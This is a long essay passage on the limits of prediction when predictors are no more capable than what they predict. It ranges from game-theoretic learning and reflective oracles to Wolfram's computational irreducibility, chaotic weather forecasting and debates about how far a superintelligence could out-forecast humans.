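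The two explanations seem to fit different cases. The box with two lights involves no hard computation, since anyone who knows which word went in can say which light will flash. Gijsbers's explanation suits Scriven's original case, where the agent has to reproduce the predictor's reasoning. Takács sides with Gijsbers and thinks the underlying problem is predicting oneself, because learning a prediction changes the brain it was about. But a changed brain can still make the same decision, as when someone reads that she will order soup and then orders it.

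Ismael's explanation has two parts. First, a list of past events, however long, fixes the future only if nothing else could interfere, and a predictor inside the universe can never establish that. Determinism therefore does not guarantee a perfect embedded predictor. Second, if every route from the data to the event runs through the prediction, the prediction can disturb the event. Ismael considers such disturbances negligible for someone predicting tides in New Zealand, but very disruptive in social life, where people act partly on what they think others expect of them. The second part seems to explain more. Dorst points out, against those who blame imprecise measurement, that a device may operate so soon and so simply that small errors would not matter.

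### Devices that infer each other

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a related result that does not depend on motives, deadlines or computing power. A device has a setup, which includes the question it must answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both are functions on the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device "weakly infers" a variable if, for each value the variable can take, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the variable has that value. A device infers another device if it infers the other's conclusion. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. The theorem is that "No two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other."

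An example in Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows why. Someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and at the same time asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. Suppose both are right. If Bob answers yes, Alice must answer yes, which means Bob answered no. If Bob answers no, Alice must answer no, which means Bob answered yes. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one of them is wrong. If the devices were not distinguishable, these two questions might never come up together, and each device might be able to infer the other.

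The theorem applies to any two distinguishable devices, equal or not. In a set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others, and it need not be the most complex. Wolpert gives the example of a grid in which each cell holds a purple and a yellow particle, each spinning up or down. The purple device's setup is the row, and the yellow device's setup is the column. Each device's conclusion is the spin of the particle of its color. If the two spins always agree in one row and always disagree in another, the purple device can infer the yellow one. The yellow device can't infer the purple one, because every column then contains a cell where the spins agree and one where they disagree.

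These two devices have the same design, yet one can infer the other. So the theorem allows one of two equals to be infallible about the other, but they cannot both be. It also rules out only a guarantee of being right, so a married couple who can guess each other's restaurant order nineteen times out of twenty do not violate it.

### Forecasts that people hear

Most people aren't trying to prove social scientists wrong, but when they hear a forecast and go on pursuing their ordinary aims, they may still change the outcome. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his best-known example, depositors hear that a sound bank is failing and ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Forecasts can also be self-defeating. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026)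 discusses a standard example in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut doesn't happen.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a public forecast can still be correct under certain conditions, and Herbert Simon applied the idea to elections. The forecaster has to find a fixed point, which is a forecast that stays true after people react to it. Suppose a candidate who is forecast to win a share p of the vote actually wins 0.6 − 0.2p, because some of her supporters stay at home when she looks strong. A forecast of 60 per cent produces 48 per cent, and a forecast of 48 per cent produces 50.4 per cent. The pollster can find the forecast that stays true by solving p = 0.6 − 0.2p, which gives 50 per cent.

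A fixed point always exists if the result changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of zero or higher than a forecast of 100 per cent, so the two must be equal at some forecast from zero to 100 per cent. The same reasoning works for any quantity with finite upper and lower bounds. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general theorem, due to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once. They thought the conditions normally hold.

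Scriven objected that in an election with two candidates, the result may well jump when the forecast passes 50 per cent, because the predicted winner changes there. Suppose that a candidate gets 52 per cent if the forecast puts her at 50 per cent or lower. If it puts her any higher, some of her supporters vote for the underdog and she gets 48 per cent. Every forecast of an exact share is then wrong, though a forecast of "between 48 and 52 per cent" would be right however voters reacted to it. The contrapredictive voter in the referendum is an extreme case, because the forecast can only be 0 or 1.

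Harel describes other jumps. An election with ten voters and two candidates can produce only eleven different shares, voters usually see rounded figures, and many shoppers will pay $39.99 for something they would not buy at $40. Counting whole votes matters little in a large electorate. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast will be right to within a single vote. Creative reactions are a more serious problem. If people respond by inventing something nobody had thought of, the forecaster cannot say in advance how the result depends on the forecast, and so has no equation to solve for a forecast that will come true.

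Even where a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast. Scriven noted that Simon's pollster, unlike the voters, knows how they would have voted without a forecast and how a forecast will affect them. A rich contrapredictive voter could pay for another poll, learn both, and upset the result. The pollster's advantage is therefore information, and he may be less intelligent than many of the people whose votes he forecasts.

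The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data can be a poor guide to how people will react to a new policy. Economists had estimated relations, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, from years in which governments followed particular policies, but these relations depended partly on what firms and workers expected. If a government tries to lower unemployment by allowing more inflation, firms and workers may come to expect higher prices and set wages accordingly, and then the old relation no longer holds. A model could therefore forecast well while a policy lasted and still be useless for judging a new one.

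The Lucas critique is compatible with modelling such reactions. Lucas wanted models of how people form expectations and make decisions, and in the rational expectations models he helped develop, economists solve for a fixed point, much as Simon's pollster does. The critique also doesn't require people to be as capable as the economists who study them. A shop steward can notice that prices are rising faster and ask for a larger pay rise without knowing any economics.

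### Which systems the argument covers

The Lucas critique concerns reactions to policy, whereas the arguments about predictions apply only where the components learn of the prediction, or work it out, and react to it. Rummens and Cuypers note that astronomers can safely ignore the effect of their own calculations on Jupiter's orbit. A historian of the Roman Republic can likewise ignore her subjects' reactions. Who hears a prediction matters more than what it is about. Scriven pointed out that a prediction of a comet's return might lead people to intercept the comet and destroy it.

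Customers are unlikely to defeat a supermarket's private sales forecasts, because they don't know what it expects them to buy and would seldom change their shopping if they knew. If reactions to forecasts were the main reason for social scientists' poor record of prediction, their unpublished forecasts should be much more accurate than their published ones.

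## What game theory proves about equals who learn about each other

A supermarket's rivals have reason to guess what it expects of them, while its customers have little. When two supermarkets set their prices, each tries to work out what the other will charge, knowing that the other is doing the same. "I think she will cut her price" becomes "she thinks that I think she will cut her price", and the reasoning has no obvious end. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have worked out when it does end and what players can learn about each other over many rounds. The players in their models often reason equally well, so the theorems bear directly on premise 2, that an investigator cannot adequately model an agent at its own intellectual level.

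### Guessing what others will guess

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will judge prettiest. Economists study this kind of reasoning with a simpler game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, so she guesses 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to reason like that guesses 22.2, and one who goes a step further guesses 14.8. Players can also reason down from the top. Two thirds of the average can never be more than 66.7, so nobody should guess more than that. But if nobody does, then nobody should guess more than 44.4, and so on down to 0. Perfectly rational players would all guess 0 if they all knew that the others were perfectly rational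 too.

In an ordinary group, a player who guesses 0 will probably lose. If half of a large group guesses 33.3 and the other half guesses 22.2, the average is 27.8 and the best guess is two-thirds of that, about 18.5. The players who guessed 22.2 are off by 3.7, while a newcomer who guesses 0 is off by 18.5. A newcomer who reasons one step further than the players who guessed 22.2 guesses 14.8, which is also off by 3.7. To do clearly better than the others, she would have to know how far they reason, and she can't find that out by reasoning further herself.

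Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with groups of students. Their first guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, and no one guessed 0. When the students played again after seeing the results, their guesses fell from round to round.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explained such results with a model in which players reason for different numbers of steps, and each believes that everyone else reasons for fewer. Players who do no steps choose at random. The share of players who do each number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of steps. If the average is 1.5, about 22 per cent of players do no steps, 33 per cent do one, 25 per cent do two and 13 per cent do three. A two-step player ignores the possibility that others do two or more steps, so she believes that 40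 per cent of them do none and 60 per cent do one. She therefore expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 26.7. By the same method, a three-step player guesses 23.9. The average of all the guesses is about 33.5, which makes the best guess about 22.3. Players who do more steps guess closer to 22.3, but a player who does three has little to gain from doing more.

Camerer and colleagues found that averages between one and two steps account for the results of nearly 100 games. They assumed that each player can model only players below her own level, as the parity claim says of investigators, because people have limited working memory and tend to be overconfident about their relative skill. They also tried a version in which players recognise others at their own level, but it fitted five sets of data less well and is harder to solve because it requires a fixed point at every level. *Heterogeneous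 quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports further experiments in which players underestimated one another, though only in some games.

This evidence shows that people often overlook their equals, but they might be able to model them if they tried. People also make mistakes when they don't need to model anyone. When only two players try to guess two thirds of their average, the lower guess is always closer, so a player who chooses 0 can't lose, whatever the other player is thinking. More people choose 0 in this version than with three players, but far fewer than the model predicts. In other games, people do well without much insight into each other. When players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a certain number of firms, the number who enter is very close to the number there is room for, even the first time they play.

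*Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) extends the cognitive hierarchy model to games in which players take turns and revise their beliefs about each other's levels as they play. But a player who has ruled out equals from the start cannot discover that she is facing one, because Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, never raises a probability above zero once it is zero.

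### Learning from a grain of truth

Equals can learn to predict each other if neither rules out the strategy the other is actually following. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows what each outcome is worth to her and has beliefs about the other's strategy, meaning a complete plan for what to do after any series of moves. She updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to them. Her beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. If both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their predictions eventually become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only her own strategy.

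A simple case shows why a small probability is enough. Suppose two players each have two possible moves, and one of them follows one of 1,000 strategies, none of which involves chance, without trying to predict the other. Before each round, the other player predicts the move that most of the remaining strategies would make. Each time she is wrong, she can eliminate at least half of them, so after nine mistakes only her opponent's actual strategy is left, and she makes no more mistakes however long the game lasts. If the strategies involve chance, she learns the probabilities instead. Against someone who tosses a fair coin, the best possible prediction is that heads will come up half the time.

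The theorem does not require either player to be more capable than the other, so it contradicts premise 2 wherever its condition holds. But it requires the game to go on forever. Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that in long but finite games, the condition no longer guarantees play close to an equilibrium.

It is also hard to find a set of strategies for which both players can satisfy the condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example that works, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then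 defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, her best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so each player has allowed for what the other really does. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may be a strategy outside the set, so each player may do something the other has not allowed for.

### Why rational players may never learn

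The economist John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this problem is general. A standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each believes the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias from past rounds. If A thinks heads is even slightly more likely than tails, her best reply is to show heads for certain. B reasons in the same way, so both make definite choices while believing the other is choosing by chance. Neither has given any probability to the rule the other actually follows.

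Nachbar proved that in games like this one, no set of strategies can have four properties at once. The first is that the players learn to predict each other. The second is that the set includes simple variations on each strategy, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. The third is that for every strategy that uses chance, the set includes one that doesn't, and that makes only moves the chance-based strategy would make with at least some fixed positive probability. The fourth is that each player can find a strategy in the set that is a best reply or close to one.

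In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved a result that doesn't depend on the players' initial beliefs. They changed the prizes in matching pennies so that neither player knows how much the other wants to win. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. The players' tastes stay the same, but each knows only her own.

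Suppose that after ten rounds B seems to be alternating, and A expects tails next. A wants to match, so she will show tails. If B predicts A well, B will expect this and show heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. The same thing happens with any pair of definite choices, because one player would always want to change. So for both to predict well, at least one of them has to choose at random.

But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both moves are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127, then a 0.127 chance of a cone and a 0.873 chance of chips must be worth exactly as much to B as a 0.127 chance of a coke and a 0.873 chance of a milk shake. Her tastes could have been any of a continuous range of values, but she could have reached only finitely many predictions by round eleven. The chance that her tastes make the two moves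 exactly equal in value under any of those predictions is therefore zero. The proof is harder for players who care about later rounds, because they can plan ahead, but the conclusion is the same.

Foster and Young's theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and, in every equilibrium, both players use all their moves with some probability. Before play begins, small random amounts change the payoffs once, and each player learns only her own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational, care less about later rounds than earlier ones, and learn only from the moves they see. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that their play does not settle near an equilibrium. A player learns to predict the other if her forecast probabilities get close to the true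 probabilities on average, so she doesn't fail merely because she can't foresee a random move.

Making both players slightly less exact can help, but making them cleverer would not, because the theorem already assumes that they reason without mistakes. The players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* accept a move that is nearly as good as the best one. They test their hypotheses about each other against recent moves and replace those that fail. If they test carefully enough, their play is close to an equilibrium most of the time. Much of the difficulty in Foster and Young's game therefore comes from players reacting to differences in payoff too small to matter to most people.

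### Ideal learners that leave each other out

The grain of truth problem also arises for AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But no program can compute what AIXI will do, so an environment that contains a second AIXI isn't among those the first one considers.

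Limiting the agent to possibilities that are easier to compute doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent considers every program that takes up to a million steps to choose a move. If it compares these programs by running them, it needs far more than a million steps, so it has left out agents like itself. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because the agent then needs more than a billion. Leike and colleagues called this typical, since a Bayesian agent "usually needs to be more powerful than its environment". That remark is close to the parity claim, including the part about more capable investigators. An agent with a high enough limit can consider all the agents with a lower one, but not its equals.

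*Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a way out that uses an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers no program could work out. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probability that a given program will output 1. If asked whether this probability is greater than 0.3, for example, the oracle answers yes if it is greater and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly 0.3, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. The programs it answers questions about can also consult it, even about themselves.

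The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle says. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where either answer is acceptable. This solution doesn't work for the voter who sees a prediction and does the opposite, because that prediction has to be 0 or 1.

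Players with such an oracle can ask about each other instead of simulating each other, so they avoid an endless chain of "I think that you think". Programs can use the oracle to produce a whole set of environments. Leike and colleagues proved that this set includes environments containing ideal learners who consider every environment in the set. Each learner therefore has a grain of truth about "other Bayesian agents of equal power". Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for several agents acting together.

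No ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate a reflective oracle. It starts with a few questions and looks for rough answers that are consistent with what the relevant programs do in their first few steps. Then it adds more questions and more steps, revising earlier answers when it gets stuck. The answers converge to those of a true reflective oracle, but nobody can tell at any given time how close they are, so a player with a deadline cannot rely on them.

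In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended the method from two possible actions to any finite number. They also proved that it meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in repeated games with known rules, which the 2016 paper had not fully shown. The result is consistent with Nachbar's theorem because the set of strategies lacks his third property. For some of its random strategies, the set contains no deterministic strategy that plays only moves the random one might make. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because the payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary amounts. The oracle also has some freedom in how it treats programs that never finish, which can make two moves exactly equal in value, as random play requires.

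All the players have to use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree about ties and about programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues found it hard to justify assuming that people share an oracle, though they suggested the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Their work shows that equals can in principle hold accurate beliefs about each other, but it gives little reason to think that two rival firms do.

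### What accurate prediction leaves out

If the players don't know the rules of the game, a grain of truth may not be enough for them to play well. Leike and colleagues describe a player of matching pennies who always shows heads while her opponent repeats heads, heads, tails. The opponent wins by matching, so she loses two rounds out of three. If she always showed tails, she would win two out of three, at least until her opponent reacted. But she thinks it very likely that any change would leave her with nothing forever, so she never switches. She can predict every round correctly and still be badly wrong about what would happen if she did something else.

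Leike and colleagues address this problem with Thompson sampling. A player picks one of her hypotheses at random, with more likely ones picked more often, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. She therefore sometimes tries things she would otherwise avoid. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches one, even if at first they don't know the rules or that there are other players.

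*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of agents that also predict their own actions. These agents use a reflective oracle too, and they give more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world with two agents that run similar programs has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so each agent gives extra weight to the possibility that others resemble it. What it learns about itself is then evidence about them. For example, if two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate. This counts against the parity claim for agents that are alike, but two agents could do equally well on every test and still have too little in common for either to learn much about the other by examining itself.

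### The scientist who only watches

Foster and Young's feedback loop depends on the players acting on their predictions and seeing each other's actions, so a scientist who watches in secret is outside it. Foster and Young noted that an observer may find regularities in the players' average behaviour even if the players never learn to predict each other. Their example is a rule called fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the other will show heads as often as in past rounds and plays the best reply to that. In ordinary matching pennies, where the prizes are equal, each player's share of heads approaches one half. An observer who knows the rule and the players' initial guesses can also predict each move by keeping count of the past ones, though the players go on making mistakes about each other.

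An observer who doesn't know the rule still has to include it among her hypotheses, but, like the historian of the Roman Republic, she doesn't have to model anyone who is modelling her. She can also study a single move for a year, even if she works at the same speed as a player who takes a million steps to choose each move and has to finish before it is due.

The researchers who developed cognitive hierarchy models were in this position, studying people like themselves. In their model, no player considers anyone at her own level or above, but the researchers described players at every level and used a single parameter to account for average behavior in many games. They could do this without predicting each student's guess.

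Someone who only watches a game cannot learn everything about its players. If two players cooperate for 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, an observer cannot tell from the record whether either would have retaliated against a defection, because nobody defected. A cleverer observer with the same record might make a better guess from what she knew about similar players, but to find out she would have to get one of them to defect. If players in matching pennies choose by tossing fair coins, no observer can expect to predict more than half of their moves unless she can predict the coins.

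Secrecy also matters in the guessing game. An economist who knows that students reason for 1.5 steps on average can forecast an average guess of 33.5 and be about right if she keeps the forecast to herself. If she announces it and everyone believes her, they will all guess 22.3 and the forecast will be wrong, as would any public forecast they believed other than 0.

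## The view that complexity is the obstacle, whatever the components

The guessing game is hard to forecast because its players think about one another. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that systems with no thinking parts can be just as hard to predict. He agreed with the parity claim that prediction is hard because observers are no more capable than what they observe, but he thought this was true of storms as well as societies.

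### Rule 30 and the search for shortcuts

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of cells, each black or white, changes colour in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives the next colour for each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour.

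Suppose the first row has a single black cell and is otherwise white. The second row has three black cells, and the third runs black, black, white, white, black. Stacked in order, the rows form a triangle, much of which looks random. The centre column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white. Wolfram counted 500,768 black cells among its first million and no run of one colour longer than 22, about what a fair coin would give. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he reported that the column had not begun to repeat within a billion steps.

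Many successes of theoretical science are shortcuts. With the formula for a single planet's orbit, an astronomer can find where the planet will be in a thousand years without working through the years between. Some cellular automata have shortcuts too. Under Rule 90, as in the ring of components that defeated the ten-bit model, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. In an endless row, a cell is black after 1,024 steps if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away from it was black at the start, so there is no need to work through the steps. This works for any power of two, and other numbers of steps need only a few such jumps.

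Wolfram knew of no such trick for Rule 30. He called a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it in many fewer steps than the system itself takes. He argued that such systems must exist because a universal system, such as Turing's universal machine, can imitate any other. If a predictor could always get the answer sooner than the universal system, the universal system could imitate the predictor, and the predictor would have to be faster than itself. The argument is informal, because it ignores the extra steps that imitation takes. It also rules out only a predictor that is faster in every case, and leaves open how often there are shortcuts in the cases people care about.

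### Storms and brains as equals

Wolfram's bolder claim is the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He counted any process that follows definite rules as a computation, whether it happens in a computer, a storm or a brain. According to the principle, computational sophistication has "essentially just one highest level", and almost every process that does not look obviously simple reaches it. Rule 30 therefore matches the human brain in sophistication, while a pendulum falls short.

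If so, scientists are usually the equals of whatever they study. Wolfram held that a predictor must be capable of more sophisticated computations than its target, which is close to premise 2. But the parity claim ranks an economist equal to a shopper and far above a storm, while Wolfram ranked all three as equals. He therefore had to reject the conclusion that a more capable investigator would do better. He held that the equivalence applies to any method of analysis that can actually be used, so a superhuman economist would find economies complex too.

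Wolfram suspected that astronomers do so well because theoretical scientists chose their subjects to avoid whatever their methods could not handle. They have a formula for a planet's orbit but none for the churning water behind a ship. Physicists cannot predict where each eddy will go even though water is not intelligent, which counts against the parity claim as a general account of difficulty. But Wolfram's principle gives no reason for economies to be harder to understand than water, so if they are harder, something else must explain the difference.

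### What the principle leaves open

Wolfram never formally defined sophistication. Foundalis, in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, points out that the principle is stated only in words, though he allows that the same is true of a respected thesis about what machines can compute. The most obvious precise definition equates sophistication with universality, which concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and the right starting arrangement. By that standard, an old home computer with unlimited memory is equal to a supercomputer, even though the home computer would be too slow to forecast tomorrow's weather by tonight.

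Even if a system is irreducible, an investigator may be able to go through its steps faster than it does. If each of her steps takes a thousandth of the time, she can work through a thousand years of the system's future in one year. Speed can thus give one investigator an important advantage over another, much as the side with more steps won in Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven.

The principle is also unproven. Wolfram believed that an overwhelming majority of systems without obviously simple behaviour are universal, and his best evidence was Rule 110, which is universal if its starting row is designed very carefully. Foundalis objects that nature is unlikely to supply such a row. Wolfram thought that a pattern with a simple start would often produce every possible row somewhere inside itself. Foundalis argues that this has almost no chance of happening, though his argument relies partly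 on the mistaken claim that finite automata, which are very limited machines, can carry out every computation that ends.

Wolfram had not proved that Rule 30 is irreducible either. In 2019 he offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about its central column, according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*. One is whether finding the nth cell takes work at least proportional to n. Filling in the triangle row by row means computing about n² cells, or a million to reach the thousandth row. So even if the answer is yes, there could be a method that takes about a thousand steps instead of a million.

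A system that can compute anything may still have features that are easy to predict. Foundalis proved, by checking the eight cases of Rule 110, that a pattern with a finite start always spreads one cell to the left at each step and never spreads to the right. In Rule 30, every diagonal line of cells parallel to an edge of the triangle eventually repeats, because it depends only on itself and the two lines outside it. Nobody has a formula for the central column, but half of its first million cells are black, to within a tenth of a percentage point. Similarly, an economist may find it easy to predict average spending in an otherwise irreducible system without predicting what each shopper will buy.

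### Errors that double

The first row of Rule 30 is known exactly, but forecasters never have perfect data on the present state of the atmosphere. In a chaotic system like the atmosphere, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. Wolfram doubted that chaos was a true limit on science, and irreducibility would remain even with perfect data, but chaos still limits forecasts in practice.

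Suppose that a forecaster's first error is 1 per cent of the natural range of whatever she is predicting, and that it doubles every two days. It is 2 per cent after two days, 4 per cent after four and 64 per cent after twelve. After about 13 days it is as large as the whole range, and the forecast is useless. If her observations were a hundred times better, the first error would be 0.01 per cent and the forecast would last about 27 days, which is only 13 more. In general, a forecast lasts for

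d × log₂(R/e) days,

where d is the doubling time in days, R the natural range and e the first error. To forecast a year ahead, she would have to reduce the first error to about one part in 10^55.

These numbers are a simplification, but they are close to those for real weather. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that errors in the large computer models of the time generally doubled every two to four days. Errors grow more slowly as they get larger, and stop growing when the forecast is no better than a realistic weather map picked at random.

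Chaos mainly affects detailed predictions of the atmosphere. Lorenz noted that the cycle of the seasons is highly predictable, and that scientists can ask how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would change the climate without predicting the weather on any date.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

In the example above, the forecaster can still forecast as far ahead as she likes if she measures accurately enough. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that this might be impossible for the atmosphere. Palmer (2024) explains the reasoning in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Storms contain clouds, and clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors about a storm's position and strength double about every three days, but errors about a cloud double faster, and errors about an eddy faster still. The small errors soon spread to the larger scales, so better observations of small things extend the forecast very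 little.

Palmer gives an example in which a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that its forecasts are good for seven days, and that all its errors come from ignoring what happens inside the boxes. If its builders halve the width of the boxes, they can represent smaller things, but errors about those things grow twice as fast, so the forecasts gain only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days. However often they do it, the forecasts can never last longer than

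7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Lorenz calculated that single clouds can be predicted at most about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days and the largest patterns a few weeks.

This argument depends on how the atmosphere's energy is spread between large and small scales. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that critics have objected to the combination of equations and energy spectrum that Lorenz used. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion have a finite horizon. It is also unclear how often tiny errors spoil a forecast. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often be the cause instead.

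### What learned weather models have changed

Since about 2022, researchers have trained neural networks to forecast the weather using roughly forty years of data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that such models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures with a tiny fraction of the computation. In their tests, two of these models made useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns for a little over nine days, still well short of two weeks.

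The learned models do not reproduce the effect Lorenz described. In a physics-based model, very small changes to the starting conditions grow extremely fast at first, but in a typical learned model they grow no faster than larger ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is also why the forecasts are so good. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn how those motions affect the weather on average without picking up the errors they cause.

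To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a standard mathematical stand-in for the atmosphere, with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step were about seven times worse at forecasting the slow ones than networks trained only on the slow ones at longer intervals. They then compared versions of Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model, with different time steps. The version with a one-day step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the one-hour version did so for only 2.0, and small errors grew in it much as they do in physics-based models. The one-hour version also has more chances to add its own errors, because it takes 24 steps to forecast each day. These results support using coarse models, which were more accurate here because they left out detail.

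Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. For dates throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions of another learned model, GraphCast, until its forecasts came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

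Forecasters cannot use this method to find the right starting conditions, because it requires knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also partly correct GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. But adding only the average adjustment to GraphCast's starting conditions reduced its error by just 1 or 2 per cent, so most of the benefit came from changes specific to each date. Vonich and Hakim think the simplest explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for about a month. If they are right, Lorenz's limit is too strict for the largest patterns.

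Air has no intelligence, so the limit on weather prediction, whatever it is exactly, must have another cause. Astronomers can predict a comet months ahead, while meteorologists can predict a storm perhaps ten days ahead. The parity claim cannot explain this difference, since the two groups are presumably about equally intelligent. Societies may be hard to predict for the same reason as storms, but showing this would require evidence that small errors about people grow the way errors about the weather do.

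### How much room is left above human forecasters

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the argument from chaos to investigators of any intelligence. They imagine a superintelligence with as much thinking power, memory and computing power as anyone likes, but subject to the laws of physics. It could not measure anything with perfect precision, so its forecasts of a chaotic system would fail soon after ours. A task can leave little room to outperform humans because it is easy, like noughts and crosses, or because even the best possible player would do badly. They put many predictions about chaotic systems in the second group.

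Heninger and Johnson think some predictions about people may belong there too. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or regularly, and nobody knows how much the chaos affects a whole brain. They consider it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. But much of what people do may be unaffected, since a commuter can catch the same train every morning whatever any single neuron does. A superintelligence might also predict averages better than we do, though in some chaotic systems the averages change unpredictably too.

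In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. Constraints such as the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy use have restricted human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if prediction could not improve beyond the level they allow. According to research Sotala cites, people can usually keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop. Limits can also move as knowledge improves. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists learned what to look for.

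Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest to forecast world events, in which the best participants became known as superforecasters. The contest used Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is what someone would get by always saying 50 per cent. At the end of the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. Someone would get those scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of about 65 per cent and about 57 per cent, respectively. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters could do better. But superforecasters are people too, so they did not need a higher intellectual level than the people whose decisions they were predicting to outperform other forecasters.

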